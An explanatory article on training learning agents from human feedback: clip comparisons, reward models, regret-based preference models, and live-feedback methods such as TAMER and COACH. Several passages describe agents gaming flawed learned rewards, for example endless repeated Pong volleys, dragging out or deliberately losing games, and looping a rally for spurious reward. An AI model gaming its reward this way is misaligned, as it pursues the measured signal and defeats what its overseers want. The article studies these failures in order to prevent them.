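# Practical difficulties of using human feedback as reward for learning agents

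## How a person's judgement becomes an agent's reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. As the agent acts in an environment, it receives numbers called rewards, and it gradually changes its behaviour to make their total as large as possible. OpenAI's introductory *Key Concepts in RL* describes the reward as a measure of how good or bad the current state of the world is. A chess program can take its reward from the result of the game, and a video-game agent from the score. A robot that tidies a kitchen has no result or score to use, and often the only available measure of success is the opinion of a person who watches it work.

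Researchers have been turning people's opinions into reward for more than two decades; *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites work from 2001. The technique is now best known for training language models, but much of it comes from work on games and robots, where an agent acts many times a second and the consequences of an action may appear much later. The person who supplies the feedback is called the rater.

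### An example game

In a simple ball-and-paddle game, for example, the agent and an opponent each move a paddle along their own edge of the screen and hit a ball back and forth. A player scores when the ball gets past the other player's paddle, and the first to 21 points wins. The rater wants the agent to win, and also to play attractive, attacking rallies, going for the point instead of returning the ball safely until the opponent misses.

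The game is close to Atari's Pong, a common test for learning agents. The Farama Foundation, which maintains software many researchers use to run Atari games, lists six joystick actions for Pong and the same scoring. A programmer could therefore express the first wish in one line of code that gives plus one for a point won and minus one for a point lost, but the game doesn't record whether a rally was attractive.

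### The vocabulary of reward

At every step the agent is in some state, which in the example consists of the positions of the paddles, the position, speed and direction of the ball, and the score. The agent then takes an action, such as moving the paddle up or down or leaving it where it is. Its rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. A policy may always give the same action in the same state, or it may give each action a probability. In the systems that matter here, the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters. The network often has to work from the screen alone. A single image does not show which way the ball is heading, so Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave their Atari agents the last four images at once.

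The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with less weight on later ones. The discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that textbooks write as γ, sets how fast the weight falls:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. At γ = 1, a point won ten minutes from now counts as much as a point won immediately, and at γ = 0 only the present step counts. Christiano and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for Atari games, with about 15 steps per second. Because γ is applied at every step, a reward one second away keeps 86% of its weight and one ten seconds away keeps 22%.

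The value of a state is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows its policy. The value of an action in that state is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the action's value minus the state's value, and it measures how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average in the same state.

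In this example, the numbers are invented, a whole shot is one action, only the current point counts, and there is no discounting. The ball comes in high, and the agent can attack, which wins the point 75% of the time, or return safely, which wins it 50% of the time. The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so attacking is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and returning safely is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the policy is to attack 40% of the time and return safely otherwise, the value of the state is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2.

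| Shot | Value of the shot | Advantage if the agent attacks 4 times in 10 | Advantage if the agent always attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Safe return | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

An action's advantage is always relative to a particular policy. In the last column, the attacking shot is as good as before, but its advantage has dropped to zero because the agent now plays it every time, which has raised the value of the state to 0.5.

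A ten-second rally contains about 150 steps and ends in a single reward of plus or minus one. The decisive action may have been a shot four strokes earlier that pulled the opponent out of position, or the opponent may just have missed. Working out which earlier actions a piece of feedback refers to is called credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem back to a statement by Marvin Minsky in 1961. It explains that credit assignment is hard because feedback in most tasks is late and noisy and carries little information about its causes, so a lucky outcome looks much like the result of a good decision. When a human rater says "good" during a rally, the learning algorithm also has to determine which of the last few dozen actions the praise was for.

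### A task that is easy to recognise and hard to specify

The best-known example of a task without a usable programmed reward is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot that consists of a single jointed leg. Anyone watching can tell whether Hopper has done a backflip, but it is much harder to write a formula that gives high numbers to backflips and low numbers to everything else.

The AI company OpenAI tried both routes. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) the developers report that they spent two hours on a reward function of their own, and they print the code. In words, it comes to this:

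reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward drift)

Joint effort here is high when the robot drives its joints in the direction they are already moving. The formula has no term for landing upright or for whatever makes a flip look good, so both have to come about as by-products of spinning fast and high. The robot learned to flip with this reward, but the developers thought the flip was much less elegant than the one learned from human judgement.

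The flip trained from human feedback took about 900 comparisons between pairs of short clips and less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Christiano and colleagues describe a robot that flips, lands upright and repeats. They supplied the feedback for this task themselves, so the result is little evidence of what an outsider would have achieved. The task also has no score, so the claim that this flip is more elegant rests on two short animations and the developers' own opinion of them. The comparison of effort is better supported. A person who could only choose the better clip did at least as well as people who could write code using the simulator's variables, and took less time.

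Learning from demonstrations is an established alternative to learning from feedback, but a person cannot easily demonstrate a backflip with a one-legged robot's body. Christiano and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer feedback whenever a robot has many joints and a very non-human shape. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a system that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator. This could also be a problem in the example game, where the rater may recognise an attacking rally but play poorly.

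### Two ways to collect the judgement

A rater can compare recordings after the event. The agent plays on its own, and software cuts its play into clips, which are short recordings of its observations and actions. The rater sees two clips side by side and says which is better, that they are equal, or that they cannot be compared. Each judgement is called a pairwise comparison. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, clips lasted one to two seconds, and the instructions asked raters to pick the clip "in which better things happen". In the example game, one clip might show a steep shot that wins the point and the other a harmless return. The rater doesn't have to score either clip, because an algorithm later finds numbers that fit the choices. Christiano and colleagues chose this format mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

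The alternative is live reward, a positive or negative signal that the rater gives while watching the agent act. The rater sees the steep shot, presses a key for "good", and the signal applies to what the agent has just done. This resembles animal training, and MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) draw on the comparison in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They point out that people have taught animals to guide the blind and detect explosives with little more than simple signals of approval and disapproval. Much of the research on live reward builds on TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009.

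### Why a reward model stands in for the rater

In principle, either kind of feedback could go straight to the agent, but the agent needs more of it than people can practically give. Christiano and colleagues say that deep reinforcement learning systems require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Each of their own Atari runs lasted 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps a second. A rater who rewarded all of it live would need about 23 forty-hour weeks for one run of one game. The training also used 16 copies of the game in parallel, so nobody could have followed it live without slowing it down enormously.

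The usual solution is to train a reward model on the rater's judgements. The model learns to predict the rater's feedback and supplies reward for all the play that the rater never sees. It is typically another neural network, which takes in what the agent saw and did and outputs a number. The training algorithm treats that number exactly as it would treat a score.

The rater has to review only a small fraction of the agent's behaviour. In the Atari runs with human feedback, the rater answered 5,500 comparisons, each between two clips of 25 steps. The clips covered at most 275,000 steps, which is about five hours of footage and 0.55% of the run. The paper gives the share as less than 1%. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), the announcement of the same work by Google's laboratory DeepMind, gives it as around 0.1%. That is lower than these settings imply, but the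 share is small by any of these figures.

Live reward can also train a reward model. *Deep TAMER* (2017) assumes that the rater's signals follow some hidden function of what the agent does. It learns that function by ordinary supervised learning, predicting the rater's signal from the agent's recent experience. COACH, the method MacGlashan and colleagues propose, instead lets each signal change the policy directly, without a reward model. They used it to teach a physical robot five behaviours. But such an agent learns only while somebody is giving feedback, and Christiano and colleagues judge this infeasible for Atari games.

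Besides saving hours, a reward model separates what the agent should achieve from how to achieve it, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Developers can then examine the goal apart from the behaviour and train a more capable agent on the same reward model. The separation also moves most of the credit assignment from the rater to the agent. In the example game, the rater only has to recognise a good rally, and the training algorithm has 926 hours of play in which to find the paddle movements that lead to one.

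All this assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour. The paper lists this as an assumption that can fail, for instance where the only possible outcomes are yes and no. The assumption clearly holds for the backflip. In a game to 21 points, it holds for some of what the rater cares about, such as a winning shot inside a clip, but is more doubtful for anything that can only be judged from the whole game.

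The reward model is also only an estimate from a small sample of play, and the policy is trained to maximise it even where it is wrong. Christiano and colleagues saw this on Pong, in a test where a program that knew the true score stood in for the rater. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The early clips came from an agent that could barely play, so a reward model fitted to them captured only part of what counts in the game. In their main experiments, they kept asking for comparisons throughout training so that the reward model also learned from clips of the agent's newer behaviour.

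## Labelling pairs of clips, step by step

In the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, the agent's training, the rater's comparisons and the reward model's training run asynchronously, but the steps are easier to follow in order.

### From play to a recorded label

At first the agent's policy is random. Clips of its play last 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) in Atari games and 1.5 seconds in simulated robot tasks. Raters needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, but for longer clips the time per comparison grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips for which this was true. They also tried single frames on the robot tasks and concluded that single frames would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

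The next step is to choose which clips to pair. If the pairs were random, the rater would spend much of the time labelling pairs whose labels the reward model can already predict. The team therefore trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the labels, and looked for pairs on which their predictions differed. A pair is worth showing to the rater if the models put the chance that the rater will prefer the left clip at 90%, 50% and 10%, but a label would probably add little if the predictions are 90%, 88% and 93%. The software checked ten times as many pairs as the rater would see and kept those with the largest variance between predictions. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it gave worse results than random selection.

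The rater then answers by pressing one of four keys. The Atari raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, and they had to play the game for five minutes before they started rating. For Pong, they were told that knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle was good and letting it past the agent's own was bad. They were also told to judge only what they saw in the clip, not how the agent had got into its situation.

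The software stores each answer as the two clips plus a pair of weights. The weights are 1 and 0 if the rater prefers the first clip, 0 and 1 for the second, and 0.5 each for a tie. The software discards pairs that the rater could not compare.

### From labels to a reward

A label applies to a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward at every step. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues add up the reward model's outputs over each clip and assume that the rater tends to prefer the clip with the larger sum. If the sums are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the rater prefers clip 1 is

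P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It works much like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. If the two clips' summed rewards are 2 and 1, the probability that the labeller prefers the first clip is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73.

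Raters also sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. The team allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random. Half of the random answers favour clip 1, so the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71.

Training then adjusts the reward model to give higher probabilities to the raters' answers. The penalty for each label, called the cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's answer. In the example, the loss is 0.35 if the rater picks clip 1 and 1.23 if the rater picks clip 2. The allowance for random answers matters most when the model is confident. If the sums differ by 10 and the rater picks the lower one, the loss is about 10 without the allowance and about 3 with it, so one accidental wrong answer has much less effect on the model.

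A label doesn't identify which of the 25 steps made a clip better. But over hundreds of comparisons, raters may keep choosing clips in which the ball gets past the opponent, whatever else happens in them. The model can then fit those labels by giving high reward to the moments when the ball gets past and little to the rest.

The software rescales each of the three models' outputs, then averages them to get the agent's reward. Christiano and colleagues trained the agent with policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, because these work relatively well when the reward function keeps changing. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen, since a network could have inferred the reward from it without learning anything about the game.

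The procedure then repeats with clips of the agent's newer play. In the Atari runs, the rater first compared 500 pairs of clips from the untrained agent. The reward model trained on these comparisons before the agent started learning, so that the agent would be less likely to settle early into a bad policy. After that, the rate of labelling roughly halved each time the number of training steps doubled. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, which gave the newer play more weight.

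### What the labels cost and how well they worked

Raters took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average. The simulated robot tasks used 700 labels each and the Atari games 5,500, and Christiano and colleagues reported between 30 minutes and 5 hours of rater time per task. At 5 seconds each, 5,500 labels would take more than seven and a half hours, so the Atari raters must have averaged close to 3 seconds. The team estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that computing for one Atari run cost about $25.

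These tasks all had a programmed reward. When the agent learned from human labels, the team hid this reward from it and used the reward only to measure the results. They compared this with training directly on the programmed reward, and with training on labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher programmed reward.

On the eight robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's labels to equally efficient, except on one task where they did better. With 1,400 labels from the program, agents did slightly better on average than those trained on the true reward. The team tentatively suggests that the learned reward also favoured behaviour that usually comes just before success, which would make the task easier to learn.

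The seven Atari games were harder. On Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, 3,300 labels from the program were enough to match or nearly match the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, the agent came close to matching it but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a lot but never matched it. Human labels usually worked as well as the same number of program labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer program labels. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this may be because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true reward.

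These results are good evidence that the method can work, but weaker evidence of how reliably it works with people. The curves for the true reward and for the program's labels average three runs on Atari and five on the robots, but Christiano and colleagues did only one run per task with human labels. On two of the robot tasks, one of the authors gave the feedback because time was short.

### Reproducing the method

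Rahtz, a programmer, rebuilt the system as a side project and described the work in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). He had expected it to take three months, but it took about eight and cost about $850 in rented computing.

Rahtz spent most of that time finding mistakes, not writing the code. At first the agent would not learn at all, and it took him a couple of months to discover that the system was normalising the rewards and the screen images incorrectly. Checking how well the reward model predicted the labels hadn't helped, because its accuracy was good throughout. Later, while tidying the code, he found an error in how it applied dropout, which switches off random parts of the reward model during training. The code was switching off different parts for each of the two clips in a pair. When he corrected this, training stopped working altogether,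 although the prediction accuracy looked exactly the same as before.

The system was unreliable even when it seemed to work. His simplest test was to train a dot to move to the middle of a square. When he ran three more copies of a run that had succeeded, the settings he had trusted worked only one time in three. A Pong agent took about ten hours to train, so repeating each run several times took a lot of computing time. If other versions of the method are nearly this unstable, a single run per task, as in the 2017 human experiments, gives little evidence of how often the method would succeed.

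Rahtz eventually trained agents on Pong, with a program supplying the labels, and on Enduro, with human labels. He used a single reward model, randomly chosen pairs and a constant rate of labelling, so the ensemble and the falling label rate were not essential, at least for those two games.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

Prediction accuracy is a poor check on the reward, partly because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. Suppose two clips of 25 steps have sums of 2 and 1. Adding 0.1 to the reward for every step raises the sums to 4.5 and 3.5, but the difference is still 1, so the predicted probability is still 0.73. The same is true for any constant and any pair of equally long clips, so no number of such comparisons could determine the constant. Christiano and colleagues note that the position of the rewards is "underdetermined"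 and shift them to an average of zero, which fixes the constant by convention.

An episode is one complete run of the task, such as one game. If every episode lasts the same number of steps, the constant adds the same amount to every episode's return, so the best policy stays the same. The choice of constant becomes a problem when the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts.

Suppose the true reward in the example game is +1 for each point won and −1 for each point lost, each game to 21 is one episode, and there is no discounting. The table gives invented figures for three ways of playing. The last two columns add a constant to the reward at every step.

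| Way of playing | Final score | Steps | True return | With +0.01 per step | With −0.02 per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | 21–15 | 2,160 | **6** | 27.6 | −37.2 |
| Return everything safely | 21–19 | 6,000 | 2 | **62** | −118 |
| Let every ball past | 0–21 | 630 | −21 | −14.7 | **−33.6** |

The agent does best by attacking under the true reward, by dragging out the game with the small positive constant, and by losing as fast as it can with the negative one. But all three reward functions predict the same answer to every comparison between clips of equal length.

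*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler case. An agent on a grid gets −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, so it should reach the goal quickly. If adding a constant turns the −1 into +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In the paper's own experiments, learning in tasks of this kind failed catastrophically without a workaround.

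One remedy is to treat a clip that reaches the end of the episode early as if it continued to full length with zero reward. Adding a constant to the reward for each real step then adds less to that clip's total, so comparisons with it carry some information about the constant. Another remedy is to remove the variation in length. Christiano and colleagues did this by not telling their Atari agents when a game ended, so that one game ran into the next and an agent could not reduce the number of steps by losing quickly. They did so for a different reason, which was that the end of an episode can itself reveal the task. In the example game, an agent that sees play stop whenever someone reaches 21 learns something about the task that no rater told it. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and comparisons, also contains a warning against episodes of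 variable length.

### What the rater's answer means

The formula also assumes that raters judge a clip by the sum of the rewards inside it, which is called the partial return. This may not be what people do. The clips in a pair almost never start from the same state, and a rater may take into account how good or bad the agent's position was to begin with. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones available. For a clip with states s and actions a, the two quantities are

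partial return = sum over the steps of r(s, a)

regret = sum over the steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

V\*(s) is the value of the state if the agent acts as well as possible from there. Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each term in the regret is therefore the negative of the action's advantage under the best policy. Regret is zero if every choice was the best available, and otherwise positive. To turn regret into a prediction, Knox and colleagues use the same formula as before but replace the summed reward with the negative of the regret.

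The earlier example of the high ball shows the difference. Each whole shot again counts as one action. An attacking shot was worth 0.5 and a safe return 0, so the best policy attacks, and a safe return has a regret of 0.5.

| Clip | What happens | Partial return | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | High ball. The agent attacks, but the opponent reaches the ball and wins the point. | −1 | 0 |
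| B | High ball. The agent returns it safely and the opponent misses. | +1 | 0.5 |
| C | Ball in the far corner. The agent just reaches it, which is the best it can do, and play continues. | 0 | 0 |
| D | High ball. The agent returns it safely and play continues. | 0 | 0.5 |

If raters judge by partial return, 88% will prefer B to A, because B won the point. If they judge by regret, only 38% will, because the agent made the better decision in A but was unlucky. Between C and D, partial return predicts an even split, since nobody scored in either clip. Regret predicts that 62% will prefer C, where the agent did as well as it could from a bad position.

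In a task without chance, regret has a simpler form:

regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

A clip's regret is what the agent could have achieved from the start of the clip, minus the sum of what it did achieve and what it could still achieve at the end. If nothing is random, regret and total reward predict the same preference between two complete games that start in the same state, because the start values are equal and nothing is left to gain once a game is over. The disagreement between the two measures comes from cutting play into clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives this finding as a reason for simulating comparisons between complete episodes instead.

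### Which reading fits people better

To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects on Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk and taught them a simple delivery game. A van on a 10 × 10 grid earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, lost a little for each move and gained a little for each coin. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars, so the researchers knew what reward the subjects were supposed to have in mind. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed subjects who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

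Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, but both left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. Regret's average cross-entropy loss was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing at even odds. These losses correspond to giving the rater's actual answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%.

A second test supports the same conclusion. The researchers took pairs with the same difference in partial return and found that the answers also depended on the van's prospects, which partial return leaves out. Subjects tended to prefer the clip in which those prospects had improved more between start and end.

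The choice also affected what agents learned from the answers. When Knox and colleagues fitted reward functions to small sets of human comparisons, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With large sets, both methods led to near-optimal driving, although the agents trained with regret usually scored slightly higher. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the partial-return results, and without that batch the method did worse than driving at random.

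A theoretical argument also favors regret. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that loses 10 half of the time and wins some amount the other half. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. A perfectly consistent rater who judges by partial return ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing whether the win is 11 or 9, so the labels can't show whether the agent should gamble. A rater who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the win is 11 and the safe option when it is 9. Inconsistent answers would help the partial-return method here, because how often a rater chooses one clip over the other gives some idea of the size of the difference in reward.

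The human result should be treated with caution because it comes from one small game with no randomness. Without randomness, the quality of the van's decisions and the change in its prospects are equivalent, so the researchers couldn't tell which one people were judging. The later paper *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate models. The two models would predict different preferences between A and B in the table above, where the better decision had the worse result.

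Regret also demands more of the rater, who has to recognise good play. *SP3O* (2026) identifies this as the model's main assumption and proposes a compromise between regret and partial return. The delivery game was a fairly tough test of this assumption, since the researchers designed it so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was not. A fast rally would be harder still to judge for a rater who plays poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training and the wording of the question can change which model people's answers follow. The 2017 instructions emphasised events in the clip, which pointed raters towards partial return.

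Partial return is still more common, partly because it is much easier to compute. Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible play under each reward function the algorithm evaluates, and that play changes whenever the reward function does.

### When the algorithm assumes the wrong reading

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why the 2017 method worked even if people judge by regret. An algorithm that assumes partial return fits numbers whose sums over clips account for the labels. If the labels come from regret, those numbers are the advantages relative to the best policy. For the high ball, they are 0 for attacking and −0.5 for a safe return.

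The agent then uses these advantages as its reward, and in principle this does no harm. The best action in every state gets 0 and every other action gets less, so an agent that maximises the total will choose the best action each time. It may also learn faster, because it no longer has to wait for the end of a rally to find out that a shot was poor. The discount factor no longer matters, since the most the agent can get from any later state is 0.

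This holds only if the numbers are exact, but a reward model fitted to a limited set of labels will have errors. Knox and colleagues show that the errors become dangerous when the best action in some state no longer gets exactly 0 and the agent can return to a state it has been in before. If a safe exchange of shots that brings the ball and paddles back to where they started earns +0.01 in total instead of 0 or less, the agent can collect that reward repeatedly by never finishing the rally. An undetermined constant can produce this error.

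The opposite mistake is also possible. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) constructs a case in which people judge by partial return while the algorithm assumes they judge by advantage, and the agent learns a goal that conflicts with theirs. The paper proposes a model in which people judge a clip by the sum of its reward and the value they expect from its final state. If people ignore the final state, that value is zero and the model reduces to partial return, so an algorithm that uses it can still recover what they want.

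## Giving reward while the agent plays

In a live session, the rater watches the agent play the ball-and-paddle game and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad". In many systems, several quick presses make the signal stronger, and some systems use a slider instead of keys. At 15 actions a second, the agent has chosen several more paddle movements by the time the rater reacts to a shot. Unlike a comparison, which refers to specific clips, a keypress is linked to the agent's actions only by its timing. The learning algorithm therefore needs one rule for deciding which actions the rater was judging and another for deciding what the signal measures.

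### Which action the rater meant

TAMER handles the delay by treating it as random. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds and choose a probability distribution for how long reactions take. The credit a step gets from a keypress is the probability that the rater was reacting to that step:

credit of a step = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = time since the step ended to x = time since it began

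Here f is the probability density of the rater's delay in seconds, and the credits for one keypress add up to 1. In one of their tasks, Knox and Stone treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely.

Suppose the agent in the example game hits a steep attacking shot and the rater presses "good" 0.4 seconds later. At 15 steps a second, the window from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press contains six steps, so each gets a credit of 1/6. The paddle met the ball in one of these steps. The movements in the three steps before it probably helped, and those in the two steps after it had no effect on the shot.

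MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A rater who takes 0.8 seconds causes a worse error, because the shot falls outside the window and all the credit goes to movements the agent made after the ball had left the paddle. A longer window avoids this but makes the signal less precise. *Deep TAMER* uses a window from 0.2 to 4 seconds, which at 15 steps a second would spread the credit over 57 steps and give each less than 2%. The ball could cross the screen more than once in that time, so the praise might also cover an earlier, weaker shot.

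### Learning to predict approval

TAMER uses these credits to train a model of the rater, written Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback for taking action a in state s. When a signal h arrives, the algorithm compares it with the model's average prediction for the recent steps, weighted by their credits:

error = h − (sum over recent steps of credit × Ĥ(s, a))

Suppose the rater's "good" counts as 1 and the model's average prediction for the six steps was 0.2. The error is 0.8, so the algorithm adjusts the model to predict more approval for steps like these. A single keypress doesn't show whether the rater liked the shot or the movements around it. But over many keypresses, movements that only happened to be near the shot should sometimes occur without praise, and the model should then predict less approval for them.

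At each step the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It does not add up future feedback, so its discount factor is effectively 0. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive rater has already thought about an action's consequences. For example, a rater can immediately praise a shot that pulls the opponent out of position, even if the point comes four strokes later. The rater does most of the credit assignment, and the algorithm only has to account for the rater's reaction time. The method therefore depends on how well the rater can foresee the consequences of each action.

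The agent also does not need to try actions at random. If it keeps making a poor choice, the rater keeps pressing "bad" until the agent predicts less reward for that choice than for another, and switches. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their tasks, but note that it fails if the rater doesn't know about some good actions.

### What TAMER achieved

Knox and Stone first tested the method on Tetris, in which the player stacks falling pieces and clears complete lines. The agent chose where each piece should land, which gave the rater more than a second per decision, so the software could assign each signal to the latest piece. Nine people, four of them without a computer science background, trained agents. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. An earlier learning program had needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines.

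TAMER learned quickly but did not reach a high level of play. Programs that searched directly for a good policy learned nothing in their first 500 games but eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game. In *TAMER* (2008), their first report on the method, Knox and Stone suspect that the agent's simple linear model and small, constant learning steps limited its performance.

Delay mattered in the other test, Mountain Car, where a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb out. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. On average, the agents trained by the 19 raters beat an ordinary learning agent tuned to learn fast. A second ordinary agent, tuned for results over 20 attempts, caught up with them after about five attempts. The quality of the rater made a visible difference, as agents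 trained by the five least successful raters did somewhat worse than the second ordinary agent.

*Deep TAMER* replaces the linear model with a neural network that takes screen images as input. A network this large would normally need far more feedback than a person can give in a few minutes. So before the rater starts, part of the network learns to compress screen images from random play into 100 numbers, and the rater's signals only have to train the small remaining part. The software also stores every signal with the steps in its window and trains on these stored signals about once every 10 steps, while the rater gives a new one about once every 25 steps.

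In the test, nine people each played two games of Atari Bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up better than their trainers. Agents using the original TAMER on the same images learned nothing useful, and neither did two standard deep reinforcement learning methods in the same 15 minutes.

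This is strong evidence that a person can train an agent to do something better than the person does. But bowling is a favourable case, because only a few choices matter in each roll: where to stand, when to release the ball and whether to make it spin. A rally in the paddle game involves many more choices, and they come faster.

### Three things a keypress could measure

The other rule concerns what the signal means. The simplest choice is to treat it as a reward, like a point in the game. TAMER treats it as a judgement of the action's long-run worth. COACH, the method of MacGlashan and colleagues, treats it as the action's advantage. With f for the signal and π for the agent's current policy, the three readings are:

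| The signal is | Formula | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a reward | f = r(s, a) | maximises f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + … |
| the action's long-run worth | f = Q\*(s, a) | takes the action with the highest predicted f |
| an advantage | f = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) | takes the action more often if f is positive, less often if it is negative |

Q^π and V^π are the values of the action and the state under the agent's current policy, while Q\* is the action's value if the agent plays as well as possible afterwards. TAMER only needs the rater's numbers to rank the actions correctly, not to match Q\* exactly.

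The same keypress can push the agent in different directions. Suppose an agent that attacks 40% of high balls has just attacked one, and the rater gives mild praise worth 0.3. The agent's current estimate for this shot is 0.5 because earlier praise was stronger. The learning rate, which sets how far one signal moves the agent, is also 0.5.

If the signal is a reward, the agent adds the discounted feedback it expects to receive later. Here that is 0.4, so the new evidence is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the estimate rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the signal is the shot's worth, as in TAMER, later feedback is irrelevant. The estimate falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.5) = 0.4 because the rater pressed "good" less firmly than before. If the signal is an advantage, the agent doesn't compare it with an estimate, so any positive signal makes the shot more likely. In a simple policy with one adjustable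 number, the chance of attacking rises from 40% to about 42%.

### When praise fades

People often give less praise for the same action once the agent does it regularly. The advantage also shrinks in this way. In the earlier high-ball example, an attack's advantage fell from +0.3 to 0 as the agent went from attacking 40% of the time to always attacking.

Such signals are a poor guide to good play when an agent treats them as reward. With the same 40% policy, a rater who gives exact advantages gives an average of 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0 per high ball. The average is also 0 if the agent always attacks or never does, so the agent cannot use total feedback to tell which policy is best. The feedback becomes misleading if the rater praises attacks but does not punish safe returns. The agent then receives an average of 0.12 per high ball at 40% and nothing once it always attacks, which is the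 best policy. With these numbers, it would maximise its reward by attacking exactly half the time.

TAMER can go wrong too, because it stores praise from different stages of training in one model. Suppose a beginner misses almost every high ball, and each miss is worth −1. Its first safe return has an advantage of +1, so the rater gives it +1. Once the agent returns everything safely, an attack has an advantage of only +0.5. TAMER's model still contains the old +1 for the safe return, so the agent keeps playing safe. The rater can correct this only by punishing a shot that once deserved praise. MacGlashan and colleagues report that fading praise can even make a TAMER agent unlearn behaviour it had mastered.

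Their evidence that people give feedback this way comes from an experiment with a virtual dog on a grid. Participants had to train the dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. They rated each step on a slider from −50, labelled as a mild electric shock, to +50. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds, it cut through the forbidden cells, took a legal detour or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the ratings of the first step.

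People who had seen the bad dog gave this step an average of +9.8. Those who had seen the dog take the detour gave −18.3, and those who had seen the best route gave −10.8. People praised or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before, which contradicts the assumption of any method that treats the judgement of each action as fixed.

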